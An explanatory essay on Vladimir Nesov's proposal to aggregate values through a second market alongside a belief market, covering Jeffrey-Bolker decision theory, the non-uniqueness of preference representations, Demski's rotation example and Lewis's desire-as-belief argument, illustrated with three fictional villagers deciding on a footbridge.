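# Can Markets for Beliefs Also Aggregate Values?

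## A proposal to run one market for beliefs and another for values

A group that has to act as one, such as a household or a government, needs a shared view of what will happen and of which outcomes are better. Belief aggregation combines the members' probability distributions into one, and prediction markets are a familiar way to do it. Value aggregation combines the members' rankings or utility functions into one, and the familiar method is voting. In March 2025 Vladimir Nesov suggested that value aggregation might be a form of belief aggregation, building on mathematics he had worked out in a 2009 post. He proposed writing each person's preferences as two probability measures and running a market for each measure.

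### Three villagers and a bridge

Ana, Ben and Chloe manage a fictional village's money and must decide together whether to build a footbridge. An old railway station on the far bank may reopen. If it does, the bridge will bring crowds through the village. Otherwise, it will be a quiet short cut to the woods. Ana keeps a shop and wants the crowds, Ben wants the short cut, and Chloe mostly cares about the cost. They also disagree about whether the station will reopen.

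A probability is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly a person expects something. A probability measure, written P, assigns probabilities to events consistently, so that the probabilities of mutually exclusive events add up and the probabilities of all possible outcomes total 1. A utility is a number that measures how good one person considers an outcome. The expected utility of a choice is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of each outcome's utility times its probability.

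| | Probability that the station reopens | Utility of a bridge with the station | Utility of a bridge without it | Utility of no bridge | Expected utility of the bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.8 | 90 | 10 | 55 | 74 |
| Ben | 0.2 | 10 | 90 | 55 | 74 |
| Chloe | 0.5 | 40 | 40 | 55 | 40 |

For Ana the sum is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 10 = 74, which is more than 55, so she favours the bridge. Ben also gets 74, because his probabilities and his values are both the reverse of hers. If a leaked timetable persuades Ben that Ana is right about the station, the bridge falls to 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 90 = 26 on his scale and he turns against it. The timetable changes what he expects to happen, but it would not change his dislike of crowds.

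Most theories of group choice require at least the Pareto condition, under which the group prefers A to B if every member does. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls this the weak version. The strong version adds that the group is indifferent if everyone is, and that it prefers A if at least one person prefers A and nobody prefers B. Neither version applies while Chloe opposes the bridge. If she resigned, Ana and Ben would be unanimous and the condition would require the bridge, even though they agree on it only because they disagree about both the railway and the crowds. Mongin calls this kind of agreement spurious unanimity and argues that whoever chooses for the group should give it no weight.

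The villagers could at least trade on the station. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2004), in *Prediction Markets*, describe the basic contract, which pays $1 if a specific event occurs and nothing otherwise. At a price of 50 cents, Ana expects to make 30 cents on every contract she buys because she thinks each is worth 80. Ben thinks each is worth 20, so he expects to make 30 cents on every one he sells. Chloe expects no profit either way. If Ana is willing to stake more than Ben, her buying pushes the price up, and the price at which buyers and sellers balance serves as the group's probability.

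That reading needs some care, because Wolfers and Zitzewitz assume risk neutrality, meaning that traders care about their average winnings and not about how much those winnings vary. They also treat the market as if it were one representative person with expectations, and warn that the market's median expectation can differ from that of its traders. Still, a group needs one representative set of expectations if it is to act as a single agent.

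The contract also needs a settlement, the event or ruling that fixes what it pays. Here, the settlement is whether trains stop at the station by the agreed date, and somebody loses money either way. But nothing the railway does will show that Ben's 90 for a quiet short cut was too high.

### Markets for predictions, votes for values

That difference between forecasts and goals shaped the post Nesov was replying to. Richard Ngo, who had recently left OpenAI to do independent research, published it in March 2025 as a rough sketch of what he called coalitional agency. He wanted a theory of agents that would hold at every scale, treating a country, a company and a human mind all as coalitions of smaller agents that cooperate and compete. In his terms, Ana, Ben and Chloe could also be three drives inside one person.

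Ngo asked what agents who each maximise expected utility would become if they merged. The standard answer, from a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, is that under certain assumptions the merged agent also maximises expected utility, with a utility function that is a weighted average of the members' functions. Ngo thinks this is too rigid. For example, if Alice and Bob each value cake strictly in proportion to how much of it they get, a weighted average that favours one of them gives that person all the cake. Equal weights leave the merged agent indifferent to how the cake is split, so the smallest bribe could decide it.

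A commenter objected that agents with such tastes should accept equal weights. The merged agent would give the cake to whichever of them was cheaper to supply, and if neither knew beforehand which one that was, both could expect to gain from the deal. Ngo agreed that this holds for idealised bargaining. He worried that if bargaining is even slightly less ideal, each side has reason to deceive the other about costs, and the one who learns that it will get no cake has reason to walk away.

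The larger issue in the post is honesty, because in general the only way to learn another agent's utilities is to ask, and the agent can lie. Ngo therefore looks for incentive-compatible procedures, in which each participant does best by following the rules. The best-known example is dividing a cake by letting one person cut and the other choose. Ngo proposes that a coalition use separate mechanisms to predict, act and evaluate.

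Members make predictions by trading in a prediction market. They buy what they think is underpriced and sell what they think is overpriced. They can specialise in what they know, and anyone who spots a logical inconsistency between prices can profit by removing it.

Ngo proposes choosing actions by auction, because one bidder has to win control of a whole plan. Someone who expects a complicated plan to happen can make money by predicting any part of it, but someone who wants it to happen needs all the parts to happen together. Ngo takes the auction model from *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023), in which the winning bidder pays the reward it promised and collects whatever reward follows.

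Ngo proposes putting values to a vote because, unlike predictions, they "have no ground truth feedback signal", which a prediction market needs. He borrows a voting rule from *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021), under which each option wins with a probability equal to its share of the votes. If the market and the voting system can be made to work together, one could define a coalition's beliefs as the prices in its market and its goals as the results of its votes. Ngo described the work as vague and tentative.

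### Nesov's reply

Nesov replied in a comment on the post that discussions of how to aggregate values and how to aggregate probabilities "feel disjoint", and he pointed to a way to connect them. In Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker's version of decision theory, two probability measures over the same set of possible worlds can represent a person's preferences. The first, P, is ordinary probability. The second, Q, which Nesov calls shouldness, is calculated by multiplying each world's probability by its utility and rescaling so that the total is 1. An event's Q divided by its P is called its desirability, and equals its expected utility up to a choice of scale.

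If values can take the form of a probability measure, then perhaps tools for combining probability measures can also combine values. Nesov said only that the formulation "gestures at" this. He suggested setting up two markets of the same technical type, a belief market whose prices give the group's P and a value market whose prices give the group's Q, instead of a market meant to quote expected utilities directly.

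He remarked that markets seem easier to set up for probabilities than for expected utilities. He did not say why, but one reason is that only probabilities add. Ana's 0.8 for the station and 0.2 against it sum to her probability that one or the other happens, so a trader can make a safe profit by correcting prices that don't add up. Given a bridge, Ana's utilities are 90 with the station and 10 without it, but the prospect of getting one or the other is worth 74 to her, not 100. The construction of Q weights each utility by its probability, which gives 72 and 2, and these do sum to 74.

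On Nesov's account, any fundamental problem with aggregation seems to remain unchanged after the reformulation. Critics of value aggregation often complain that different people's utilities have no common unit. Ana could double every utility in her row and still make the same choices, since 148 beats 110 just as 74 beats 55, but her numbers would then count for twice as much in any sum with Ben's. Nesov accepts this complaint and extends it to priors, the probabilities people start from before they see the evidence. Suppose Ana started at 0.8 and Ben at 0.2, and neither has made a mistake since. Until the station opens or fails to open, the village has no neutral way to decide whose starting point deserves more weight.

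He also conceded that these could not be "prediction" markets in the usual sense, because nothing like the railway exists to settle a contract on shouldness. The payout would depend on "what the coalition will settle on eventually". Nesov called this "somewhat circular". If the villagers consult the value market while making up their minds, its prices help produce the verdict that later determines what the contracts pay, so traders would be betting partly on the effect of their own bets.

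He answered only that logical induction already has to deal with similar issues. *Logical Induction* (2016) presents an algorithm that assigns a probability to every sentence in a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, and refines those probabilities as it computes. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains the idea through a stock market. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 50 cents represents a belief of 50 per cent. Very roughly, a process that sets these prices is a logical inductor if no trading strategy that a computer can run in a feasible time, and that risks only a limited amount, can make unlimited profits from them.

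Nesov did not say which feature of logical induction he had in mind. He most likely meant how it handles claims that no outside event will settle by a convenient date. A logical inductor has to price claims about very distant digits of π long before anyone can compute them, and if those digits are hard to predict, it learns to give each one about a 10 per cent chance of being a 7. It also prices claims about its own probabilities, which is similar to the circularity in the value market.

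### What would count as a reduction

In mathematics, a reduction solves one problem by translating it into another and translating the answer back. Under the standard set by Nesov's concession about priors, the two markets only have to make value aggregation no harder than belief aggregation, which has open problems of its own. To meet that standard, the proposal still needs an encoding, a pooling rule and a workable market.

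The encoding has to turn each person's values into a probability measure without losing anything that matters to choice. From Ana's P and Q alone, someone should be able to work out that she ranks the bridge above no bridge, and how she would rank any other pair of options. The encoding also has to work for anyone whose preferences fit expected utility theory.

An opinion pool, the rule that combines several probability measures into one, then has to suit both P and Q. A linear pool takes the weighted arithmetic average of the members' probabilities. A geometric pool takes the weighted geometric average for each world and rescales the results to sum to 1. If Ana and Chloe have equal weight, the linear pool gives the station a 0.65 chance of reopening, and the geometric pool gives it about 0.67.

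The gap widens when the measures represent what people want. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) take an approach related to Nesov's, but they give each agent one distribution instead of two and define an outcome's utility as the logarithm of its probability. They count a member as better off if its expected utility is higher under the pooled distribution than under its own. They prove that with a linear pool, no member can gain unless another loses. With a geometric pool and at least three possible outcomes, there are groups in which every member gains. For Nesov's pair of measures, dividing the pooled Q by the pooled P has to yield a group ranking that the members could accept, and the Pareto condition is the natural first check on that ranking.

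Finally, the value market has to settle, with a payout that traders can anticipate and nobody can dictate. It also has to reward honest trading, so a trader who buys and sells according to what she really thinks should expect to do at least as well as one who does not. This is hard to achieve because Ben cares about the bridge as well as his winnings. If the village follows the market's prices when it decides whether to build, he has a reason to trade to influence the decision. The payout has to be large and certain enough to outweigh that reason.

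## How one person's preferences become two probability measures

Nesov worked out the encoding in his 2009 post for the simplest case, a finite list of possible worlds. A world is a complete description of how things might turn out, and each world x has a probability p(x) above zero and a utility u(x). An event A is a set of worlds. Actions count as events too, so building the footbridge is the set of worlds in which the village builds it. The expected utility of an event is the average utility of its worlds, weighted by their probabilities:

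EU(A) = (sum of p(x)u(x) over the worlds in A) ÷ (sum of p(x) over the worlds in A)

The divisor is already P(A). Two harmless changes to the utilities turn the other sum into a probability measure as well. Adding the same constant to every utility leaves all preferences as they were, and with finitely many worlds a large enough constant makes every utility positive. Rescaling is as harmless as doubling Ana's utilities was, so one can then rescale until p(x)u(x) sums to 1 over all the worlds. Setting q(x) = p(x)u(x) gives the measure Q, and the formula shrinks to

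EU(A) = Q(A) / P(A)

To apply this to Ana, we need her probability that the village will build. Suppose she thinks the village is as likely to build as not, and that its choice has no bearing on the railway. Her average utility over all the worlds is 0.4 × 90 + 0.1 × 10 + 0.5 × 55 = 64.5. Dividing every utility by 64.5 brings the average to 1.

| Event | P | Utility | Q | Desirability (Q/P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
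| Bridge and station | 0.400 | 90 | 0.558 | 1.395 |
| Bridge, no station | 0.100 | 10 | 0.016 | 0.155 |
| No bridge | 0.500 | 55 | 0.426 | 0.853 |
| Bridge (the first two rows joined) | 0.500 | 74 | 0.574 | 1.147 |

Ana ranks the bridge above no bridge, with desirabilities of 1.147 and 0.853, which are 74 and 55 in different units. Her guess about what the village will do does not affect this ranking. If she put the chance of a bridge at one in ten, her average utility would change, and so would both desirabilities, but their ratio would still be 74 to 55.

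Nesov also described the encoding geometrically. Each event is an arrow from the origin, with P as the horizontal coordinate and Q as the vertical one. The arrow for a bridge with the station ends at (0.400, 0.558), and the arrow for a bridge without it ends at (0.100, 0.016). The two events are disjoint, so both measures add, and the arrow for the bridge is the sum of these two arrows, which ends at (0.500, 0.574). An event's desirability is the slope of its arrow, so Ana prefers the event with the steeper arrow.

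Nesov treated P and Q alike and proposed updating both by Bayes's rule. If Ana learns that the village will build, her Q for the station becomes 0.558/0.574, or 0.973, and her P becomes 0.8. The station's desirability, the ratio of Q to P, falls from 1.395 to 1.216, even though her values haven't changed. The update divides every desirability by that of the event she learned, so that event now has a desirability of 1. Wolfgang Schwarz discusses a closely related effect in *A note on the scaling of desirability*. Jeffrey gave the value 0 to any proposition that is certain to be true. Schwarz shows that, unless the news was neutral, nobody can keep that convention after learning something and also hold the values of individual worlds constant. He treats the choice as one of scale, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. In all these cases learning changes only beliefs, but *Learning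 the Value of Value Learning* (2025) extends the framework to agents who also refine their values, and proves a theorem on when such refinement is worth having.

### The theory behind the encoding

Nesov derived preferences from probabilities and utilities. Jeffrey and Bolker instead asked what conditions a person's preferences must meet for some P and Q to represent them. Broome (1990) sets out their answer in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, then uses it to prove a theorem about groups.

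In this theory people have preferences between propositions, such as "the village builds a bridge", and a proposition is a set of possible worlds. There are no ultimate outcomes with a value of their own. Broome's example is a refreshing swim with friends. The swim may bring on cramp, and the cramp may end in drowning, so how much anyone wants the swim depends on how likely they think cramp and drowning are. Bolker assumed that every possible proposition can be divided in this way into narrower possible ones, which means the propositions form an atomless algebra. Nesov's finite list of worlds simplifies this picture.

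Preferences must rank all the possible propositions consistently and without sudden jumps, and they must satisfy two axioms. Under the averaging axiom, if A and B cannot both be true and Ana prefers A to B, she must rank "A or B" strictly between them. If she is indifferent between A and B, she must be indifferent between either of them and "A or B". This axiom is weaker than the independence axiom of other versions of expected utility theory, which covers mixtures of A and B at any odds, because it uses only the probabilities Ana herself gives to A and B.

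The impartiality axiom concerns a test of whether two propositions are equally probable. Suppose Ana values A and B at 50 each and C at 100, and no two of them can be true together. If she gives A a probability of 0.3 and B and C 0.1 each, "A or C" is worth 62.5 to her and "B or C" is worth 75, because C makes up a larger share of the second combination. She would be indifferent between the combinations only if A and B were equally likely. The axiom requires the test to give the same result whatever third proposition she uses, provided that it is better or worse than A and B. Jeffrey defended the axiom by saying, "The axiom is there because we need it". Broome objects that the axiom can be explained only by assuming the expected utility theory it is supposed to support, though he finds the same fault in the corresponding axiom of Leonard Savage's rival theory.

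Bolker's existence theorem states that for any preferences of this kind, there are a probability measure P and a signed measure Q (one that may take negative values) such that the person prefers A to B exactly when Q(A)/P(A) is greater than Q(B)/P(B). He developed the mathematics in *Functions resembling quotients of measures* (1966) and applied it to Jeffrey's theory in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (1967). Nesov's Q is the special case in which the signed measure has no negative values and totals 1.

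Because actions are propositions, their desirability measures how welcome the news of them would be. Broome illustrates the trouble this causes with two selfish twins who think alike. Each can act nicely or nastily. They get 5 each if both are nice and 1 each if both are nasty, and if they differ, the nasty one gets 7 and the nice one nothing. Each twin does better by being nasty, whatever the other does. Yet being nice is strong evidence that the other twin will be nice too, so its desirability is close to 5, against about 1 for being nasty. The theory therefore seems to recommend being nice, which most people think is bad advice. Broome replies that the theory works as an account of which prospects are better, even if it fails as an account of what to do. The same problem would arise in the village if the three of them would build a bridge only after a hint from the railway. News of a bridge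 would then raise Ana's probability for the station, and with it the bridge's desirability, even though the bridge would not help bring about the station.

### How many pairs fit the same preferences

Bolker's uniqueness theorem identifies every other pair that would represent the same preferences. Starting from P and Q, a new pair P′ and Q′ will do so if and only if

Q′ = aQ + bP

P′ = cQ + dP

for some constants a, b, c and d that meet three conditions. First, ad − bc must be greater than 0. Second, P′ must give a total probability of 1, so c times the total of Q, plus d, must equal 1. Third, P′ must be positive for every possible proposition. The change turns a desirability of U into

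U′ = (aU + b) / (cU + d)

which mathematicians call a fractional linear transformation. Its slope is (ad − bc)/(cU + d)², so the condition on ad − bc guarantees that whatever was more desirable before is still more desirable afterwards. If c is 0, P stays as it was and the formula reduces to the familiar freedom to change the zero and the unit of utility. Any other value of c changes the probabilities.

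Nesov noticed this freedom too. His version was P′ = αP + (1 − β)Q and Q′ = βQ + (1 − α)P, up to a constant factor. The post gives α > β as the condition for preserving the order of preference, but for these formulas the condition is α + β > 1.

When Q totals 1, as it does in Nesov's encoding, c and d must sum to 1, so P′ = (1 − c)P + cQ. This multiplies the probability of each event by 1 + c(U − 1). A positive c moves probability towards the worlds Ana likes, and a negative c towards those she dislikes. Any c between about −2.5 and 1.18 keeps all her probabilities positive. The table compares her original pair with two others.

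| | Original pair | c = 1 | c = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of bridge and station | 0.400 | 0.558 | 0.084 |
| Probability of bridge, no station | 0.100 | 0.016 | 0.269 |
| Probability of no bridge | 0.500 | 0.426 | 0.647 |
| Chance of the station, given a bridge | 80% | 97% | 24% |
| Desirability of the bridge | 1.147 | 1.013 | 1.626 |
| Desirability of no bridge | 0.853 | 0.983 | 0.659 |

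With c = 1, Ana's old Q becomes her new P, and 1.1Q − 0.1P can serve as her new Q. With c = −2, she keeps her old Q and only P changes. All three columns describe someone who wants the bridge and ranks every other pair of events the same way, but in one of them she thinks the station will probably stay closed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Decision Theory*, by Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson, calls this worse than a lack of precision, because the rival measures can disagree even about which of two propositions is more likely.

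Preferences still carry some information about P, though usually not enough to single it out. Nesov pointed out that if three worlds a, b and c are equally likely, someone who prefers a to b and b to c must also prefer "a or c" to "b or c". This holds for any utilities that fit the ranking, but different probabilities can reverse it. If a has probability 0.1, b and c have 0.45 each, and the utilities of a, b and c are 3, 2 and 0, then "a or c" is worth about 0.55 and "b or c" is worth 1.

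The person's preferences do single out P when utility has neither an upper nor a lower limit. With no upper limit, any negative c would make 1 + c(U − 1) negative for some event, and with no lower limit, any positive c would do the same. Only c = 0 is left, so P is unique.

That exception does not help Nesov's encoding. If utility has no lower limit, adding a constant cannot make it positive everywhere. If it is unlimited only downwards, a suitable change of P can still make Q positive. But Broome notes that if utility is unlimited in both directions, it remains so under every permitted transformation. Q then has negative values in every representation and can never be a probability measure. Conversely, if Q is a probability measure and differs from P, any weighted average of the two can replace P without changing any preference. So whenever the value market could quote a person's Q as a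 set of probabilities, that person's preferences do not determine a unique P.

Few people would have the unlimited utilities that put them outside the encoding, and most other theories rule out such utilities altogether. Under those theories, anyone can construct a gamble at any odds. If utilities were unlimited, that would include the St Petersburg game, in which a coin is tossed until it lands heads, and the player receives 2ⁿ units of utility if that happens on toss n. Each possible length of the game adds 1 to the expected utility, so the total would be infinite, and the theories rule out unlimited utilities to avoid this. Jeffrey's theory doesn't need to rule them out, because nobody can attach invented odds to a proposition.

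### Demski's two paths

Abram Demski described this freedom geometrically in *Probability is real and value is complex* (2018), crediting the idea to Scott Garrabrant. If preferences depend only on which arrows are steeper, the choice of axes is a convention. One can stretch or slant the whole diagram, or rotate it about the origin, which Demski calls a Jeffrey-Bolker rotation.

In Demski's example, a traveller can take a left or right path and does not know which of two equally likely worlds she is in. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city worth +1 and the right path to bandit country worth −1. In Right World, the right path leads to a pleasant village worth +0.5 and the left path to a swamp worth −0.5. She thinks she is equally likely to take either path. The table shows the effect of a 30-degree anticlockwise rotation. Demski leaves the rotated probabilities unscaled, so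 they total 0.866.

| Event | P before | Q before | Value before | P after | Q after | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left path in Left World | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.092 | 0.342 | 3.73 |
| Right path in Left World | 0.25 | −0.25 | −1 | 0.342 | −0.092 | −0.27 |
| Left path in Right World | 0.25 | −0.125 | −0.5 | 0.279 | 0.017 | 0.06 |
| Right path in Right World | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.154 | 0.233 | 1.51 |
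| Left path | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.371 | 0.358 | 0.97 |
| Right path | 0.5 | −0.125 | −0.25 | 0.496 | 0.142 | 0.29 |

The left path is better in both versions. Demski gives the gap between the two paths in Right World after the rotation as 0.9, but it is 1.45 (1.51 − 0.06). He gives the gap in Left World as "almost 4", but it is exactly 4. Neither slip affects his argument.

Before the rotation, the traveller's choice of path gave her no evidence about which world she was in. Now the chance that she is in Left World is only about 25 per cent if she goes left, and about 69 per cent if she goes right. She expects to take the wrong path, but she now values the golden city so highly that going left is still worth it. Demski admits that he has no good intuitive account of what such an agent is thinking.

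The diagram also shows why limits on utility matter. The arrow for the golden city starts at 45 degrees, so an anticlockwise turn of 45 degrees or more would bring it to the vertical or beyond, making its probability zero or negative. The arrow for the bandits limits clockwise turns in the same way. If utility were unbounded both above and below, some arrows would point almost straight up and others almost straight down, with no limit on how close they came, so even a tiny turn in either direction would take some arrow past the vertical.

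A commenter on the post objected that the traveller may know that her choice of path is unrelated to which world she is in. That would rule out the rotated version, but it is a fact about her beliefs, and someone who could see only her preferences could not discover it.

### Which pair to bring to market

The village likewise cannot tell, from Ana's ranking of the possible events alone, whether she should trade in the belief market as someone who gives the station an 80, 97 or 24 per cent chance. A simple average of her figure with Chloe's 0.5 would be 0.65, 0.74 or 0.37, so her choice of pair changes the group's forecast even though it changes nothing about what she wants. Anyone can recover Ana's preferences from her two measures, as the encoding requires, but more than one pair of measures fits those preferences. A smaller problem is that the averaging axiom does not allow a possible proposition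 to have zero probability. As Broome observes, a group whose members all rank the same propositions must therefore also agree on what is impossible.

One reply is to offer Ana more choices, such as £10 if the station reopens or £10 if it stays closed. If she takes the first, she presumably thinks reopening is likelier, and comparing bets on the station with bets on runs of coin tosses would narrow her probability down further. Savage built his theory on choices like these. He separated states of the world, which people have beliefs about, from outcomes, which they have desires about. An act assigns an outcome to every state, and Savage assumed that people have preferences over all possible acts. If those preferences satisfy his axioms, exactly one probability measure P represents them, and utility is fixed except for its zero and unit.

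The drawback of Savage's theory is that it requires a great many absurd acts. An outcome has to include everything that affects its value, so "crowds from the station cross the bridge" would be one of Ana's outcomes. Savage then needs an act that produces this outcome in every state, including those in which the station stays closed. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a more extreme example, an act that brings total bliss for everyone even if a meteor has wiped out the human race. Jeffrey thought the main advantage of his own theory was that it lets people keep their actual beliefs about what causes what. Demski agrees that Savage's axioms exclude the rotation, but regards that as cheating.

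Steele and Stefánsson describe a less demanding way to get a unique P, due to James Joyce, which adds to the Bolker-Jeffrey axioms a ranking of propositions by how likely the person thinks they are. Ana need not supply any numbers, because two probability measures that rank an atomless set of propositions in the same order are identical, as Steele and Stefánsson explain in the notes to their entry. Richard Bradley instead gets a unique P by including conditional propositions, such as "if the station reopens, the shop will do well", among the things people have preferences about. Joyce's method suits the village better, since a belief market already exists to find out what people think is likely, but it doesn't derive beliefs from preferences alone.

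Even if P is unique, it might not represent what Ana believes. Suppose she gives the station an 80 per cent chance of opening, but £10 would be worth four times as much to her if it stayed closed, because her shop would be struggling. She would then be indifferent between the two offers, since 0.8 × 1 equals 0.2 × 4. Anyone who assumed the money was worth the same to her either way would wrongly conclude that she thinks the chances are even. *Qualitative grounds of quantitative probability* makes the general point that a theorem can deliver a unique probability function without guaranteeing that it measures the person's confidence.

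Even after P is settled, Q is not fully determined, because Ana can still move the zero of her utilities. Doing so replaces Q with aQ + (1 − a)P for some positive a. If she subtracts nearly 10 from each utility, her Q for the bridge rises to almost 0.587. If she adds a very large constant, it falls almost to 0.500, which is her P. She could quote any figure between those two in the value market without misstating her preferences, and her choice would affect how much her values count in the group's Q.

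## Whether the second measure is a belief about anything

When Ana quotes 0.8 for the station in the belief market, she is giving an opinion about what the railway will do, which events will eventually support or not. Her Q for the bridge, 0.574, follows the same arithmetic, but so do the families' shares of the village's land, and nobody would call those beliefs. For Q to be a belief, it has to be about something.

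### An event for things going well

One can supply that something if utility has both an upper and a lower limit. Add an event G, "things go well", and let its chance in each world x be proportional to that world's utility:

P(G | x) = k·u(x)

Here the utilities are zero or above, and k is a constant small enough that no chance exceeds 1. The overall probability of G is then k times the average utility. By Bayes's rule,

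P(x | G) = p(x)·k·u(x) ÷ (k × average utility) = q(x)

The k cancels, and adding up the worlds in any event A gives Q(A) = P(A | G). Dividing by P(A) and using Bayes's rule again turns desirability into P(G | A)/P(G), the factor by which news of A raises the chance that things go well. With k at 1/100, Ana's numbers come out as before:

| Event | P | Chance of G in that event | Probability of the event and G together | Probability of the event given G |
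|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge and station | 0.400 | 0.90 | 0.360 | 0.558 |
| Bridge, no station | 0.100 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.016 |
| No bridge | 0.500 | 0.55 | 0.275 | 0.426 |
| Bridge | 0.500 | 0.74 | 0.370 | 0.574 |
| All worlds | 1.000 | 0.645 | 0.645 | 1.000 |

Suppose Ana goes abroad before the vote and later hears only that things went well at home. She should then believe there is a 57.4 per cent chance that the village built the bridge. The bridge's desirability is 0.74/0.645, or 1.147.

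Ana's choice of where to set the zero of her utilities becomes a choice of how strict a standard G sets. If she subtracts 10 from each utility, things cannot go well in a world with a bridge and no station. If she adds a very large constant, things are almost equally likely to go well in every world. She then learns almost nothing from hearing that they went well, so her Q falls almost to her P.

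Economists have interpreted utility as a chance of success before. *Expected Utility without Utility* (Castagnoli and LiCalzi, 1996) shows that a lottery's expected utility can be read as the probability that it does better than a second, independent lottery, which acts as an uncertain target. In the village, suppose Ana does not know how good an outcome must be to satisfy her, and thinks every standard between 0 and 100 is equally likely. An outcome with a utility of 90 then satisfies her with probability 0.9, and G is the event that the outcome meets her standard. Her standard has to be independent of what happens. If having a bridge made her harder to please, her chance of being satisfied would no longer match her utilities. Conditioning on G is a further step, which produces Q.

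The target also fills a gap in the construction. A world was supposed to be a complete description of how things turn out, so it is odd to say that things go well in a given world with probability 0.55. G splits every world in two, so something has to distinguish the halves, and Ana's unknown standard could do that. Without some such account, G is a bookkeeping device that anyone can add to her preferences, and it is unclear what could settle a contract on it.

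### Lewis's argument against desire as belief

A simpler way to turn values into beliefs would be to trade directly on the proposition that a bridge would be good. The philosopher David Lewis argued, in *Desire as Belief* (1988), and *Desire as Belief II* (1996), that no such proposition could do the job. He was defending David Hume's view that beliefs alone never rationally require a desire. The opposing thesis, as Lewis formulated it, is that a rational person desires A exactly as strongly as she believes that A is good. If V(A) is the desirability of A on a scale from 0 to 1, and Å is the proposition that A is good, then

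V(A) = P(Å)

The equation must hold in every rational state of mind, with Å as the same proposition in each. *Counterfactual desire as belief* (Williams 2010) gives the simplest version of the argument, which goes as follows when A is "the village builds the bridge".

1. Suppose the thesis holds for Ana, and she then learns A. It must still hold afterwards, so her new V(A) equals her new probability for Å, which is P(Å | A).

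2. V(A) is the average value of the worlds with a bridge, weighted by their probabilities given a bridge. Learning that there will be a bridge leaves those weights alone, so V(A) does not change.

3. It follows that P(Å) = P(Å | A). Whether the village builds must have no bearing, in Ana's eyes, on whether building would be good.

4. But that independence does not survive all evidence. Suppose Ana learns "A or Å", that either the village will build or building would be good. This rules out only worlds in which neither is true. P(Å | A) stays where it was and P(Å) rises.

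For example, suppose Ana starts with probabilities of 0.5 for A and 0.6 for Å, and the two are independent. The probability that neither is true is 0.2. If she rules that out, her probability that a bridge would be good rises to 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. But she has ruled out no world that contains a bridge, so her desire for one is still 0.6, and the two sides of the equation are no longer equal.

They stay equal only if the probability of "neither" was already zero. Russell and Hawthorne (2015), in *General Dynamic Triviality Theorems*, reach the same result by a shorter proof and call it the Pessimistic Conclusion, that whatever is not good must be the case.

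### The conditional form

*Desire Beyond Belief* (Hájek and Pettit, 2004) quotes a passage in which Lewis restated the thesis as two equations, V(A) = P(Å | A) and P(Å | A) = P(Å). He blamed the second. The construction with G needs only a version of the first, since P(G | A) is Ana's utility for A on a scale from 0 to 1. If P(G | A) equalled P(G) for every A, she would be indifferent between all events.

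So the argument does not refute the conditional form, and the evidence that caused the trouble is no longer a problem. Suppose Ana learns that either the village will build or things will go well. Her probability for G rises from 0.645 to 0.832, but her probability for G given a bridge stays at 0.74. Her probability for G given no bridge rises to 1, so she sensibly switches to opposing the bridge.

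Lewis was still unimpressed by this way out, and his reasons depend on whether everyone has the same G. If everyone does, each fully described world either contains G or does not, so its value is 1 or 0 whatever anybody believes. All rational people must then share their basic desires. Lewis called this view Desire by Necessity. He granted that it contradicts Hume, but thought it was the wrong way to contradict him.

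If instead each person has her own proposition, chosen to fit her particular beliefs and desires, Lewis thought the task became "almost trivial" and success too easy to celebrate. Ana's G fits that description, since her utilities fixed its chances. Hájek and Pettit reply that success still counts when it is easy. They point out that the proofs against the thesis all hold Å fixed while beliefs change, and that several established ethical theories let Å change too. On one of them, to call something good is to report one's own approval of it.

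Other replies dispute steps of the argument. In *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, Bradley and Stefánsson (2016) reject step 2 because it conflicts with the standard form of Jeffrey's theory, which Lewis was using. The encoding behaves as they describe. Once Ana is sure of the bridge, its desirability falls from 1.147 to 1, because P(G | A) stays at 0.74 while P(G) rises to 0.74. The simple thesis still fails, because a separate counterexample in their paper refutes every version with only two levels of goodness. The versions they defend have many levels and let the content of the value propositions change.

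Williams doubts step 4 because, even if people should always update by Bayes's rule, perhaps nobody could learn "A or Å" and nothing more. Byrne and Hájek's *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory* suggests another reply, which is to measure desire by what an act would cause instead of what it is evidence for. Williams is less hopeful about this reply, and shows that versions of Lewis's argument return under common formulations of it.

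The reply closest to G comes from Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*. He argues that a rational person desires things in proportion to their expected goodness, a view that is consistent with decision theory and that both Hume's followers and his opponents can accept. An example from Russell and Hawthorne shows why the expectation matters. A box probably contains a pair of socks but may contain a deadly python. Getting the box is probably good, but nobody should want it. The chance of G can reflect this, because a python lowers it much more than socks raise it. *A triviality result for the "Desire by Necessity" thesis* challenges Broome's thesis by showing that it and three other reasonable conditions can hold together only in trivial cases.

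### Whether the villagers are disagreeing

For a single person, then, Q can be a coherent conditional belief. A market has a problem, though, because each villager has a different G. Suppose Ben, like Ana, thinks the village is as likely to build as not. With his original beliefs about the railway, his Q for the bridge is 0.574, the same as hers. They would quote the same price in the value market, but Ana's figure is conditional on things going well for someone who wants crowds, and Ben's is conditional on things going well for someone who wants quiet.

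Suppose the leaked timetable persuades Ben that the station has an 80 per cent chance of reopening. He and Ana now agree about every fact, but his Q falls to 0.321 while hers stays at 0.574. Neither has made a mistake that the other could profit from correcting. They are like two forecasters who agree about every detail of the weather, but one is asked for the chance of rain in a west wind and the other for the chance in an east wind.

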